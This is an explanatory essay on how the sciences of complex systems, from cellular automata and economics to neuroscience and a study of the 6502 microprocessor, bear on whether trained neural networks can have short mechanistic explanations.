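# What the sciences of complex systems show about understanding systems with no short mechanistic account

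## What a compact description is and what counts as understanding

A complex system has many parts whose interactions produce behaviour that no part shows by itself. Brains, living cells, the climate and economies are common examples. Scientists have studied all four for generations and can do a good deal with what they have learned, but nobody can explain in a page how any of them works in full. Neural networks, which are computer programs that people train instead of writing line by line, are also complex systems. Researchers who try to explain these networks from their internal parts face the same difficulty, so the record of the older sciences is some evidence of how far such explanations can get.

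Reading that record takes some care with the word "understanding", because people use it for several different achievements and often claim one on the basis of another.

### Mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. The much-cited definition in *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) also requires the resulting changes to be regular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) drops that requirement, so a mechanism may work irregularly or only once.

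A mechanistic explanation shows how the activities and arrangement of a system's parts produce a phenomenon. The encyclopedia's example is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight, much of it visible, passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground. The Earth radiates the energy back as infrared, which carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases absorb, so heat enters more easily than it leaves. A reader who follows this explanation can work out that adding carbon dioxide will warm the Earth.

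A mechanism is always the mechanism of something, and which parts belong to it depends on what is being explained. The set of molecules that explains how a cell makes proteins is different from the set that explains how it divides. A mechanism also depends on how its parts are organised. A clock keeps time only because of how its parts fit together, whereas its weight is just the sum of theirs and needs no mechanism to explain it. Some philosophers also require modularity, which means that one part can be changed without altering how the others work. The minimal definition doesn't include this requirement, but anyone who removes a part to find out what it did is relying on something like it.

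### Compact descriptions

The definition of a mechanism doesn't limit how long the explanation can be. A compact description is an account of a system that is short enough for a person to keep in mind and use, yet accurate enough to reproduce the behaviour in question. The greenhouse paragraph above is a compact description of why the planet warms, but it doesn't help predict whether it will rain next Tuesday.

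Some accounts are both mechanistic and compact. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay in a neuroscience magazine, cites the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote for the nerve impulse. With four variables and a handful of constants, the equations reproduce the impulse's shape and show that it arises because sodium enters the cell quickly and potassium leaves slowly. Other accounts have only one of these properties. Kepler's laws describe the planets' orbits in three sentences but don't explain what moves the planets. A complete list of a cell's parts and reactions would describe many mechanisms but would be too long for anyone to keep in mind.

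In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording use two board games to show when a compact description is available. Tic-tac-toe has 765 essentially different positions, so a patient player could memorise a table of them, but a short list of rules is enough. A program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972 never loses. It takes the first available move from a list of eight: win, block, make a double threat, stop the opponent's double threat, take the centre, take the corner opposite the opponent's, take any corner, take any side. Lillicrap and Kording shorten the list to three rules.

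Go has no such list. Players have plenty of good advice, but each further rule still improves play, whereas in tic-tac-toe the improvement stops after the first few. The list for Go grows to more than anyone can remember long before it captures strong play. A short list is still a good compact description of mediocre Go, so whether a system has a compact description depends on how much accuracy one asks for.

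How compact a description can be also depends on its vocabulary. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from one to nine, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is hard to play aloud. But if the numbers are arranged in a three-by-three magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, every winning trio falls on a line. The game is then tic-tac-toe, and anyone who pictures the square can use its short rules.

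### Neural networks and the case for explaining how they learn

A neural network is a large mathematical function composed of many small ones, called units. Each unit takes in some numbers x, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed curve f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. In a network that recognises objects, the first inputs are the brightnesses of an image's pixels and the last outputs are scores for "cat", "bus" and so on. The weights typically start out random. A training program shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out for every weight which small change would shrink the error, makes those changes, and does this over and over. As Crook and Kästner,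 in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, point out, the designers choose the number of units, their layout and the learning rule, and training supplies the rest. Nobody wrote the procedure that the finished network follows, and the only record of it is the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how much larger a trained network is than the code that defines it. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and training then sets its millions of weights. The same is true of language models. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, fits everything needed to train and run a small one into 200 lines of Python and writes that "everything else is just efficiency". The large models in public use have many billions of weights.

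Recognising many kinds of object takes knowledge about each of them, and Lillicrap and Kording expect that, as with skill at Go, no short list could replace that knowledge. The code is already short, so they propose to explain how the system learns and to stop expecting a short account of what it has learned. They conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning may likewise be far simpler than the adult brain's connections and responses, and they suggest that neuroscientists concentrate on those rules. They concede that somebody may yet find an intermediate language, between the code and the weights, in which a trained network has a short description. The magic square is a small example of such a discovery.

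They are clearly right that the training code is short and the trained network is not. It is less clear whether the code explains what people want explained. Running the same 200 lines on recipes and on chess games produces two quite different networks, so much of what a network does depends on its training data, which is very long. Nor can anyone tell from the code how a particular network will label a particular photograph. The code is a compact description of how networks of this kind come to recognise things, but it doesn't describe how one of them tells a wolf from a husky.

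### Five things people call understanding

Scientists who say they understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, control it, repair it, rebuild it from scratch, or explain how its behaviour comes about. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others, as with sourdough starter, the culture of wild yeast and bacteria that makes some bread rise.

A baker who has kept a sourdough starter for a month can predict that it will double in size about six hours after a feed. Controlling it takes separate knowledge, such as that the fridge slows it down. If the starter turns sluggish and smells of nail-varnish remover, the baker can usually repair it by throwing most of it out and feeding the remainder more often. The baker can also easily rebuild a starter by mixing flour and water and replacing part of the mixture every day for a week or two. None of this requires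 having heard of lactic acid. A microbiologist can explain what each microbe in the starter consumes and how the acid keeps out competing microbes, and may still be unable to predict when this particular starter will peak. Somebody who has only ever followed the recipe can rebuild a starter but can't repair it when it goes wrong.

The recipe is much like Lillicrap and Kording's code, in which a few lines reliably produce something complicated with many parts. Such code gives people nearly complete power to rebuild the network and some control over it, since different data or a different learning rule will produce a different network. It offers little help in fixing one bad answer beyond retraining the network, which may not work.

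Crook and Kästner measure a person's grasp of a phenomenon by three abilities: making rough predictions without exact calculation, answering a wide range of questions about it, and controlling it or at least saying how one would. This test is reasonable when the abilities occur together, but when they don't, people have to choose between them. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, Gessell prefers a model that predicts that people will get dementia to one that explains why they do. A patient planning the next ten years might agree, but a chemist looking for a drug would not, because a forecast can be excellent without showing what to change.

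### Prediction without understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, traces this separation in research on decoding the motor cortex, a brain region that directs movement. A decoder is a program that converts neural activity recorded by implanted electrodes into the motion of a cursor or a robotic arm.

Apostolos Georgopoulos and two colleagues published an early decoder in 1986. It assumes that every neuron has a preferred direction of movement and that the neuron's tuning curve, the plot of its response against direction, is a cosine, highest at the preferred direction and falling smoothly on both sides. The decoder draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, longer the faster the neuron fires, and adds the arrows up, which anyone can do by eye. If a "down" neuron fires hard and a "left" neuron fires moderately,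 the cursor moves down and a little to the left. Researchers used the method for nearly three decades, even though it rests on two false assumptions, the cosine and an even spread of preferred directions.

In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues trained a neural network for the same job. It reached its targets faster than the standard decoder, and it makes no assumption about what the neurons represent. Chirimuuta judges it unintelligible by a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The network's users cannot say even roughly what a given pattern of firing will do until they run it. De Regt and Dennis Dieks had argued earlier that even an oracle, a black box whose predictions always came true, would not count as a scientific theory. Chirimuuta finds the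 same pattern in models of the visual system and concludes that predictive accuracy trades off against understanding. On this view, writing out the trained network's equations would not help much, because they would have too many terms and too few simple proportions.

Crook and Kästner reply that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much researchers can learn from it about the brain. They may learn more from a difficult model, if someone interprets it. Crook and Kästner separate two obstacles. Training a model does not produce an explanation, and the explanation, once found, may not be simple. Analysis after training could remove the first obstacle. The second amounts to the lack of a compact description, and they answer that understanding can draw on knowledge spread over many researchers and methods. That seems a fair answer for a science as a whole, though it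 gives up the idea that one person can hold the account in mind.

Accurate prediction does not prove that a predictor contains a compact law, even when such a law produced the data. The Transmitter describes a test in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a network on them. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the forces between the bodies, the law of gravity implied by its output changed with the part of the data they looked at. The network had used a patchwork of rules of thumb rather than the single one-line law behind the simulation. The test covered one network and one kind of data, so it cannot show that other networks would do the same.

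### Marr's three levels

People also misunderstand each other because they expect an explanation to answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, sorted these questions into levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four. The famous version, in his book *Vision* (1982), has three: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

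Marr illustrated his three levels of explanation with a cash register. The problem is addition, because the order of the goods should not change the bill and returning an item should cancel its price. The procedure is to add the digits from the right and carry. The same procedure can run on very different parts, such as cogs or transistors. Students at MIT showed this by using Tinkertoy, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

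The middle level of description is often the useful one. Suppose a chess program looks only three moves ahead. An opponent who knows this can prepare a threat that takes four moves. Knowing that the program plays chess does not reveal this weakness, and neither does a diagram of its transistors.

Pillow (2024), once an admirer of Marr's scheme, came to think that it fits many kinds of research badly, and notes that Marr's own programme for explaining vision failed. Poggio, who wrote the original statement of the levels with Marr, proposes adding learning and evolution above them in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). He suggests that a description of how a system learns may be deeper and more useful than one of what it has learned, a thesis that Lillicrap and Kording put forward seven years later. He also includes an objection from a colleague, Joel Leibo, who could not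 see how anyone would completely describe a complex system at the level of learning. The same difficulty arises in the example of the wolf and the husky.

People know what problem a trained network was meant to solve, because they set it, and they know its parts, including every weight, but they don't know the procedure it uses. Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli, who find it odd that researchers can have every connection, the behaviour of every unit and the whole training history, and still lack a meaningful understanding of the network. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network produces its outputs, and "mechanistic" interpretability looks for the internal parts and steps responsible.

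In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain why people want a mechanistic account of a neural network. Many procedures can give the same outputs, so good test results do not show which one a network uses. A network that has memorised its examples may give the same answers as one that calculates on every test, then give a different answer on the first unfamiliar case. A mechanistic account also shows where to intervene, and it might expose a system that deceives its users. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. The best division may depend on the purpose, as it does in biology, where one researcher treats a neuron as a single component and another treats it as a whole mechanism.

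Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for mechanisms inside networks. Neuroscientists also had reason to worry about their own methods after trying them on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. People have studied brains, cells, climates and economies for much longer than these networks, and still have no short account of any of them. What have they learned to predict, control, repair, rebuild or explain without one, and how?

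## Theoretical results on when a short description can exist

Mathematicians, physicists and economists have proved results about which complicated systems have short descriptions and how hard those descriptions are to find. The proofs depend on premises, and trained networks meet some of them only in part. Some people nonetheless take the results to mean that nobody will ever explain a brain or a large neural network.

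### Counting descriptions

Suppose a description is a string of zeros and ones in some fixed language, such as a programming language, and each description picks out at most one object. There is one string with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on. The number of descriptions with k bits or fewer is therefore

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1

There are 2^n strings of n bits but far fewer descriptions that are much shorter than n bits, so most strings can't be shortened by much. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than itself, whatever the value of n.

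This is true of most strings, but a particular string may be an exception. The digits of pi look random, but a short program can print as many of them as anybody wants. Trained weights are also an exception, because a training run computes them from the code, the data and a random seed, the number from which the program generates its "random" starting weights. If the machine does its arithmetic in the same order every time, those three inputs determine every weight, so the weights have a description no longer than the inputs combined.

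How much shorter the training recipe is than the weights depends on the data. For a large language model it may be no shorter, since the training text usually takes up more space than the weights. For some Go programs it is much shorter. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, so the rules of Go, the code and a seed determine its millions of weights. Apart from standard software, these would fit in a few pages.

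So a Go network can have a short description even though, as Lillicrap and Kording argue, strong play has no short list of rules. But a player could not use that description to choose a move without first carrying out the training, which took days on specialised hardware. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This measure does not account for how long the program runs or whether a person can understand it, whereas a compact description has to be usable as well as short.

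The counting argument also concerns exact copies of the weights, which nobody needs. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the string of weights but not what the network computes.

Lillicrap and Kording give a better reason for pessimism, which is that recognising many kinds of object takes knowledge about each. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories, and no one could work out from a general principle that clowns hold balloons. They also report that, as of 2019, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed versions were no easier to understand. Even if compression has improved since, a short account of everything such a network has learned looks very unlikely. A short account of how it stores and retrieves that information may still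 be possible, just as it is easy to explain the alphabetical order of a telephone directory without summarising its entries.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, considered the time needed to predict a system instead of the length of its description. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon through every orbit, because their calculations are more sophisticated than those the orbiting bodies carry out by moving. But some physical systems can carry out any computation that a computer can. No computer can find a general shortcut for predicting such a system, since the same shortcut would let it predict its own computations faster than it performs them. Wolfram calls these systems computationally irreducible. To learn their state after a million steps, one has to simulate all million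 steps or do about as much computation some other way.

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram distinguishes irreducibility from chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because nobody knows its starting conditions precisely enough. With an irreducible system, even someone who knows the rules and starting state exactly has no shortcut for predicting its behavior.

The argument is solid for systems that can act as general-purpose computers. Wolfram's further claim that irreducibility is common in nature is a conjecture. He also conceded, in the last line of the 1985 paper, that some simpler questions about irreducible systems may still have quicker answers, though how much this helps depends on which questions people care about.

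Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested it on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered. Some rules produce patterns that freeze or repeat, some produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 can carry out any computation.

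In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grainings, which replace many small-scale variables by fewer large-scale ones that follow rules of their own. They cut the row into blocks of N cells and chose a function P that turns each block into a single cell. Then they looked for a rule B satisfying

P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x

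where A^N means running the original rule A for N steps. The equation must hold exactly. If it does, anyone who cares only about the blocks can throw away the original row and run B.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. It makes a cell black when the cell and both neighbours are black, or when the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black.

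Under rule 146, a run of three black cells must have been five cells long one step earlier. The middle cell was either white with one black neighbour or black with two. It can't have been white, because the rule turns a black cell white if it is next to a white one, so the black neighbour would not have stayed black. The middle cell and both its neighbours were therefore black. Those neighbours stayed black, which requires black cells on both sides, so the cells beyond them were black too. By the same reasoning, the run was seven cells long two steps earlier and nine cells long three steps earlier. A block of three cells is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were all black at the start.

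When the cells of rule 146 are grouped into blocks, the blocks follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which black patches shrink steadily from both ends. A small change to the starting row can alter the fine pattern of rule 146 without limit, but the forecast for the blocks stays correct if the change leaves their starting colours the same.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. That number slightly overstates the method's success, because some of the coarse-grainings simplify almost nothing. For rule 110, the only elementary rule that anyone has proved irreducible, using blocks of six cells allowed them to merge just two of the 64 possible blocks. They also noticed that rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so one can predict that it will not appear after the start. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of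 cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a more useful case. Rule 184 is a toy model of one-lane traffic in which each car moves forward if the space ahead is free. Blocks of two cells reduce it to three states, which correspond to empty road, moving traffic and a jam.

The 16 rules that were not coarse-grained are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched every way of turning blocks of up to seven cells into single black or white cells, and still found no coarse-graining for any of the 16. Nobody has proved that larger blocks would not work.

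With blocks of two, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules, which is surprisingly many. Among randomly picked four-colour automata, which have tables of the same size, only about one in 16 million could be coarse-grained. The rates differ because a tiny program generates the table for the blocks, so that table is far from a typical string. They conjecture that nearly every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, and they have numerical evidence for this but no proof. Short code also generates a trained network, but it uses a great deal of data to do so, which makes the comparison only partly encouraging.

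*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, applies irreducibility to AI. It argues that an advanced AI agent and its surroundings will plausibly form an irreducible system, so studying the agent's circuits can't do better than running it where people will use it. Coarse models may give reliable but limited predictions. A commenter replied that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

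The commenter seems to be right. The post's argument also has a gap, because researchers who study a network's insides are rarely trying to save computing time, and a single run takes little of it. They want to know what the network would do in situations they would rather not create, and irreducibility doesn't make every such question unanswerable.

### Near-decomposability

Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for groupings that worked. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described systems whose groupings are much easier to find. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible.

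His example was heat in a building. In a simple version, two rooms stand side by side with a thick wall between them, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles. The four cubicles are in a row, with temperatures T₁ and T₂ in the first room and T₃ and T₄ in the second. Heat crosses a partition at a rate a and the wall at a rate c. The first room's average temperature changes only through the wall:

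d(average of T₁ and T₂)/dt = (c/2)(T₃ − T₂)

This equation still refers to individual cubicles. But if a is much larger than c, the cubicles in each room even out long before the two rooms do, so T₂ and T₃ end up close to their rooms' averages and one number per room is enough. With a = 1 and c = 0.01 per minute, a difference between cubicles in the same room almost disappears in two minutes, while a difference between the rooms takes over an hour to halve.

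A system like this can be described in layers. Someone interested in the next two minutes can study one room without considering the other, and someone interested in the next few hours can ignore the cubicles.

The account fails if the wall conducts as well as the partitions, because the rooms then never settle separately. It can also fail when each link is weak, because the links' total effect over the period that matters must be weak too. For example, a room with hundreds of small leaks loses heat quickly, and a slight draught on a thermostat can turn on the heating for the whole building.

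Simon thought evolution would favour such systems, and explained why with a story about watchmakers. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, the maker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding each part, and an unfinished assembly falls apart at any interruption. A maker who builds the watch in one go has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing it, while one who builds stable subassemblies of ten parts has about a 90% chance of finishing each subassembly.

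This reasoning probably doesn't carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished pieces. In the simplest networks, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so any modules have to come from the weights that training finds. Researchers can measure whether a network has such modules, but they can't assume it does. Simon himself raised the possibility that most of the complex systems people understand are hierarchical because people fail to understand the others.

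### Gases and markets

Temperature may be the most successful average in science. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could list their positions and speeds, but a few numbers are enough to predict how it will push on its container. For a simple gas of N atoms, each with mass m, pressure P and volume V satisfy

PV = (1/3) N m ⟨v²⟩

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. Temperature is proportional to m⟨v²⟩, so pressure depends only on the temperature, the volume and the number of atoms. It makes no difference which atom is moving fast. Collisions also keep redistributing the speeds, so the gas soon loses all trace of how it started.

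Some neuroscientists hope for a description of the brain at this middle level. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy between brain cells and atoms fails, because atoms are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of experience going back to the animal's birth. The same is true of the units in a trained network, because training gives them different weights.

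Averaging is easy when the parts are interchangeable, but it can also work when they differ. An insurer can forecast next year's total claims quite well even though no two drivers are alike, because no single driver affects the total much and most accidents are unrelated. But questions about a network are seldom about a total over its units.

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that when individuals differ, their rationality hardly guarantees that the market as a whole will behave in an orderly way. Economists already had a good theory of the rational individual, who has consistent preferences and buys the best bundle of goods he or she can afford. They had hoped that markets made up of such people would be similarly orderly.

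Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. If everyone is rational in the usual textbook sense, total excess demand z(p) has three properties. It changes smoothly, without jumps, as the prices p change. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price has no effect. And its total value at those prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell:

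p₁z₁(p) + p₂z₂(p) + … = 0

The theorem is that, as long as no price gets too close to zero, any function with those three properties is exactly the total excess demand of some population of rational people. The population needs only as many people as there are goods. Individual rationality therefore guarantees almost nothing about total excess demand beyond those three properties.

A village of two people shows how total demand for a good can rise with its price even when each person chooses sensibly. A wine grower owns ten bottles, always wants five loaves of bread and spends the rest of her income on wine. A baker owns ten loaves and always spends 30 per cent of his income on wine. Bread costs 1 a loaf. When wine also costs 1 a bottle, the grower wants five bottles and the baker wants three, so total demand is eight. When the price of wine doubles, the baker wants only one and a half bottles,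 but the grower is now much richer and wants seven and a half, so total demand rises to nine.

Both villagers are rational, but a price change moves income from one to the other, and they spend it differently. If everyone spent an extra pound in the same way, it wouldn't matter who had it, so total demand would behave like one person's. Consumers would then be interchangeable in this respect, much as atoms are.

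The theorem shows only what could happen, since its proof allows any preferences and any distribution of wealth. Real populations are less peculiar, and the economist Werner Hildenbrand later argued from household spending data that the spread of people's spending can make total demand well behaved. So predicting the market requires knowing who owns what and how people differ, as well as how individuals choose. Likewise, a researcher who understood every unit of a network perfectly might learn little about the whole without knowing how the units are connected.

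### The hardness of finding circuits

Even when a network has a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it may take too long. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) studied this problem for an ideal experimenter who has a complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system and can silence any set of neurons. The experimenter wants to know which sets are sufficient to produce a behaviour when all other neurons are silent, and which sets are "vital", meaning that silencing them always abolishes the behaviour. Ramaswamy poses six such problems, including finding the smallest sufficient set and counting the vital sets of a given size that contain no smaller vital set.

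Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked similar questions about multi-layer perceptrons, which are layered networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. One is whether, for a given network, input and number u, some circuit of at most u units gives the same output as the whole network on that input. The other is whether some circuit of at most u units matches the network on every possible input.

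All of these problems are hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues showed this for circuits by converting a well-known hard problem into a question about a network. The problem is to decide, from a list of people and who knows whom, whether there are k people who all know one another. They built a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They chose the weights so that a sufficient circuit of k + k(k−1)/2 + 2 units exists exactly when such a group does. For a group of four, the circuit has 12 units. Any quick method for finding circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly, and nobody has a quick method for that.

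Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no fast method can always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit, or get arbitrarily close to its size in percentage terms. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to many more kinds of query, including which units to silence or overwrite to change an output. Many of these are hard too, and keeping the network shallow doesn't help in general.

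These results rest on unproved assumptions. Ramaswamy relies on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Adolfi and colleagues also use it, and add further conjectures for some results. One of these, FPT ≠ W[1], implies that certain searches stay hard even when the thing sought is small. Both P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1] are weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An OpenAI system refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. P ≠ NP is still open. FPT ≠ W[1] has lost some support because it would have followed from the refuted hypothesis, but the refutation doesn't disprove it.

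Ramaswamy concludes that, unless P = NP, the experimenter will in general need a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This wording is too strong, because P ≠ NP only rules out methods whose work always grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons n, such as n³. It still allows growth between that and exponential, such as 2^√n. Theorists usually justified the stronger conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they can no longer do so.

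A worst-case result means that every fast method fails on some networks, but these may not include the networks people train. Engineers routinely solve very large logic problems that are hard in the worst case. In Song and Grochow's search, a smaller example, trying every possibility for blocks of four cells took nearly 17 billion comparisons, while abandoning hopeless branches early cut this to about 80 million. Each further cell then multiplied the work of the shortened search by roughly ten, whereas it would have squared the number of possibilities in a full search.

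Less ambitious questions can also be easy to answer. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one necessary unit, though it may also include unnecessary ones. One way is to silence units one after another until the behaviour breaks. The circuit just before the break is sufficient, and the last unit silenced is necessary to it.

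Ramaswamy acknowledges that the analysis covers only the worst case, but points out that even in easier cases, experimenters can run few experiments on an animal relative to its number of neurons. Most animals have more neurons than seconds in their lives, so even at one experiment a second, nobody could test each neuron once. That limit doesn't apply to an artificial network, which researchers can copy and test millions of times.

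Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that nobody yet knows what special structure trained networks have. They also cite experiments in which different circuit-finding methods disagreed, or found circuits that did not reproduce the network's behaviour. Those failures might come from the hardness of the problem or from poor methods, and testing the methods on systems whose workings are already known can help to tell which.

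## Analysing a microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience

A known-answer test tries an analysis method on a system that people already understand, so that they can check the method's findings. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik took the idea from his high-school mathematics teacher, who recommended trying an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but he felt that they understood the process less as the facts piled up. So in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complicated signalling pathway.

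The biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy many identical working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape, colour and size. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal pellets at the radios, and note which ones stop playing. Somebody finds that a long, extendable metal object is essential and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios work without the metal object but seem to need a graphite one. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object matters. An engineer would presumably have recognised the objects as aerials for different wavebands and seen that the switch selects between them.

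The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. This is sometimes enough to repair a radio. If a part is red in the working radios but black in the broken one, and smells of burnt paint, replacing it will probably fix the radio. But a radio can also fail because several of its adjustable parts are out of tune, even though no part or connection is missing. The catalogue doesn't help with this fault because it doesn't include the settings or what they should be.

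Lazebnik blamed the language biologists use. Their diagrams typically put a favourite protein in the middle and join it to everything else with arrows, which show that one thing affects another but not by how much. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives a value for each component, so any engineer can read it, calculate what the radio should do and compare that with measurements. Lazebnik expected the objection that cells are too complex to describe this way, and replied that a method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. He added that systems look less complex once people understand them.

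Lazebnik made up both the biologists and their results, so his radio example shows only what might go wrong. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) tells a similar story, in which researchers put electrodes on a computer's motherboard, photograph its heat and study machines damaged by hammer blows. They learn to diagnose faulty disk controllers from the heat images but still don't know how a computer works. Three years later, two neuroscientists ran a real experiment of this kind.

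### The chip and the correct answer

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, analysed the MOS 6502, a chip that came out in 1975 and ran the Apple I. An almost identical version ran an Atari games console. A group of enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and mapped every wire. Their map includes 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches.

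The list is so accurate that a program can simulate the chip transistor by transistor and run real games on it. Jonas and Kording could therefore read the voltage on every wire at every moment and disable any transistor they liked. The simulated chip also does the same thing every time. Nobody has data this good from any brain. They treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

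An electrical engineering student can briefly describe how such a chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. For example, the signals might send the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each) to the arithmetic logic unit. The unit adds them, and the sum goes into a register. The next instruction might copy the sum to memory. The chip repeats this cycle for as long as it runs.

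Each part of this account can be explained further. The arithmetic unit contains adders, each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. But the account of fetching and decoding doesn't mention any particular transistor, and it applies to both Pitfall and a payroll program. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards that account.

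### What each method found

Jonas and Kording began with the wiring. Neurons of the same type tend to connect to similar partners at similar distances, so an algorithm can sort neurons into types using a wiring diagram. They had published such an algorithm in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015), and they tried it on the part of the 6502 that holds three of its registers. One of the resulting groups contained transistors that store a bit of data between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn ones into zeros and zeros into ones, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires.

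These groups are real, and in 2015 Jonas and Kording wrote that the algorithm "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor". By 2017 they called the result "superficially impressive". The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider wiring patterns. Jonas and Kording also needed the original schematics to find out what each group did. Without the schematics, they would have known only that the transistors in each group were connected in similar ways.

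Next came lesions. To lesion a part is to remove or silence it and see what changes. Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They found 1,565 transistors that made no difference and 1,560 that stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (The four figures add up to 3,511, one too many.)

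The 6502 has no Donkey Kong transistor, though someone who found a neuron with such a specific effect might well name it after the behaviour. The game came out in 1981, six years after the chip, and the transistors do simple jobs that any program may use. The test also does not show that the 1,565 harmless transistors do nothing. It stopped at the first frame, so they may matter later in the game, and forcing a switch on has no effect if it would have been on anyway.

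Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning curves like those of neurons. They treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted the number of switches against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong, clear curves, some with a single peak and some more complicated. None of the five they show is directly connected with brightness. They suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game. The screen looks different at each stage and the chip is doing different work, so a transistor's activity can vary with the brightness without helping to set it.

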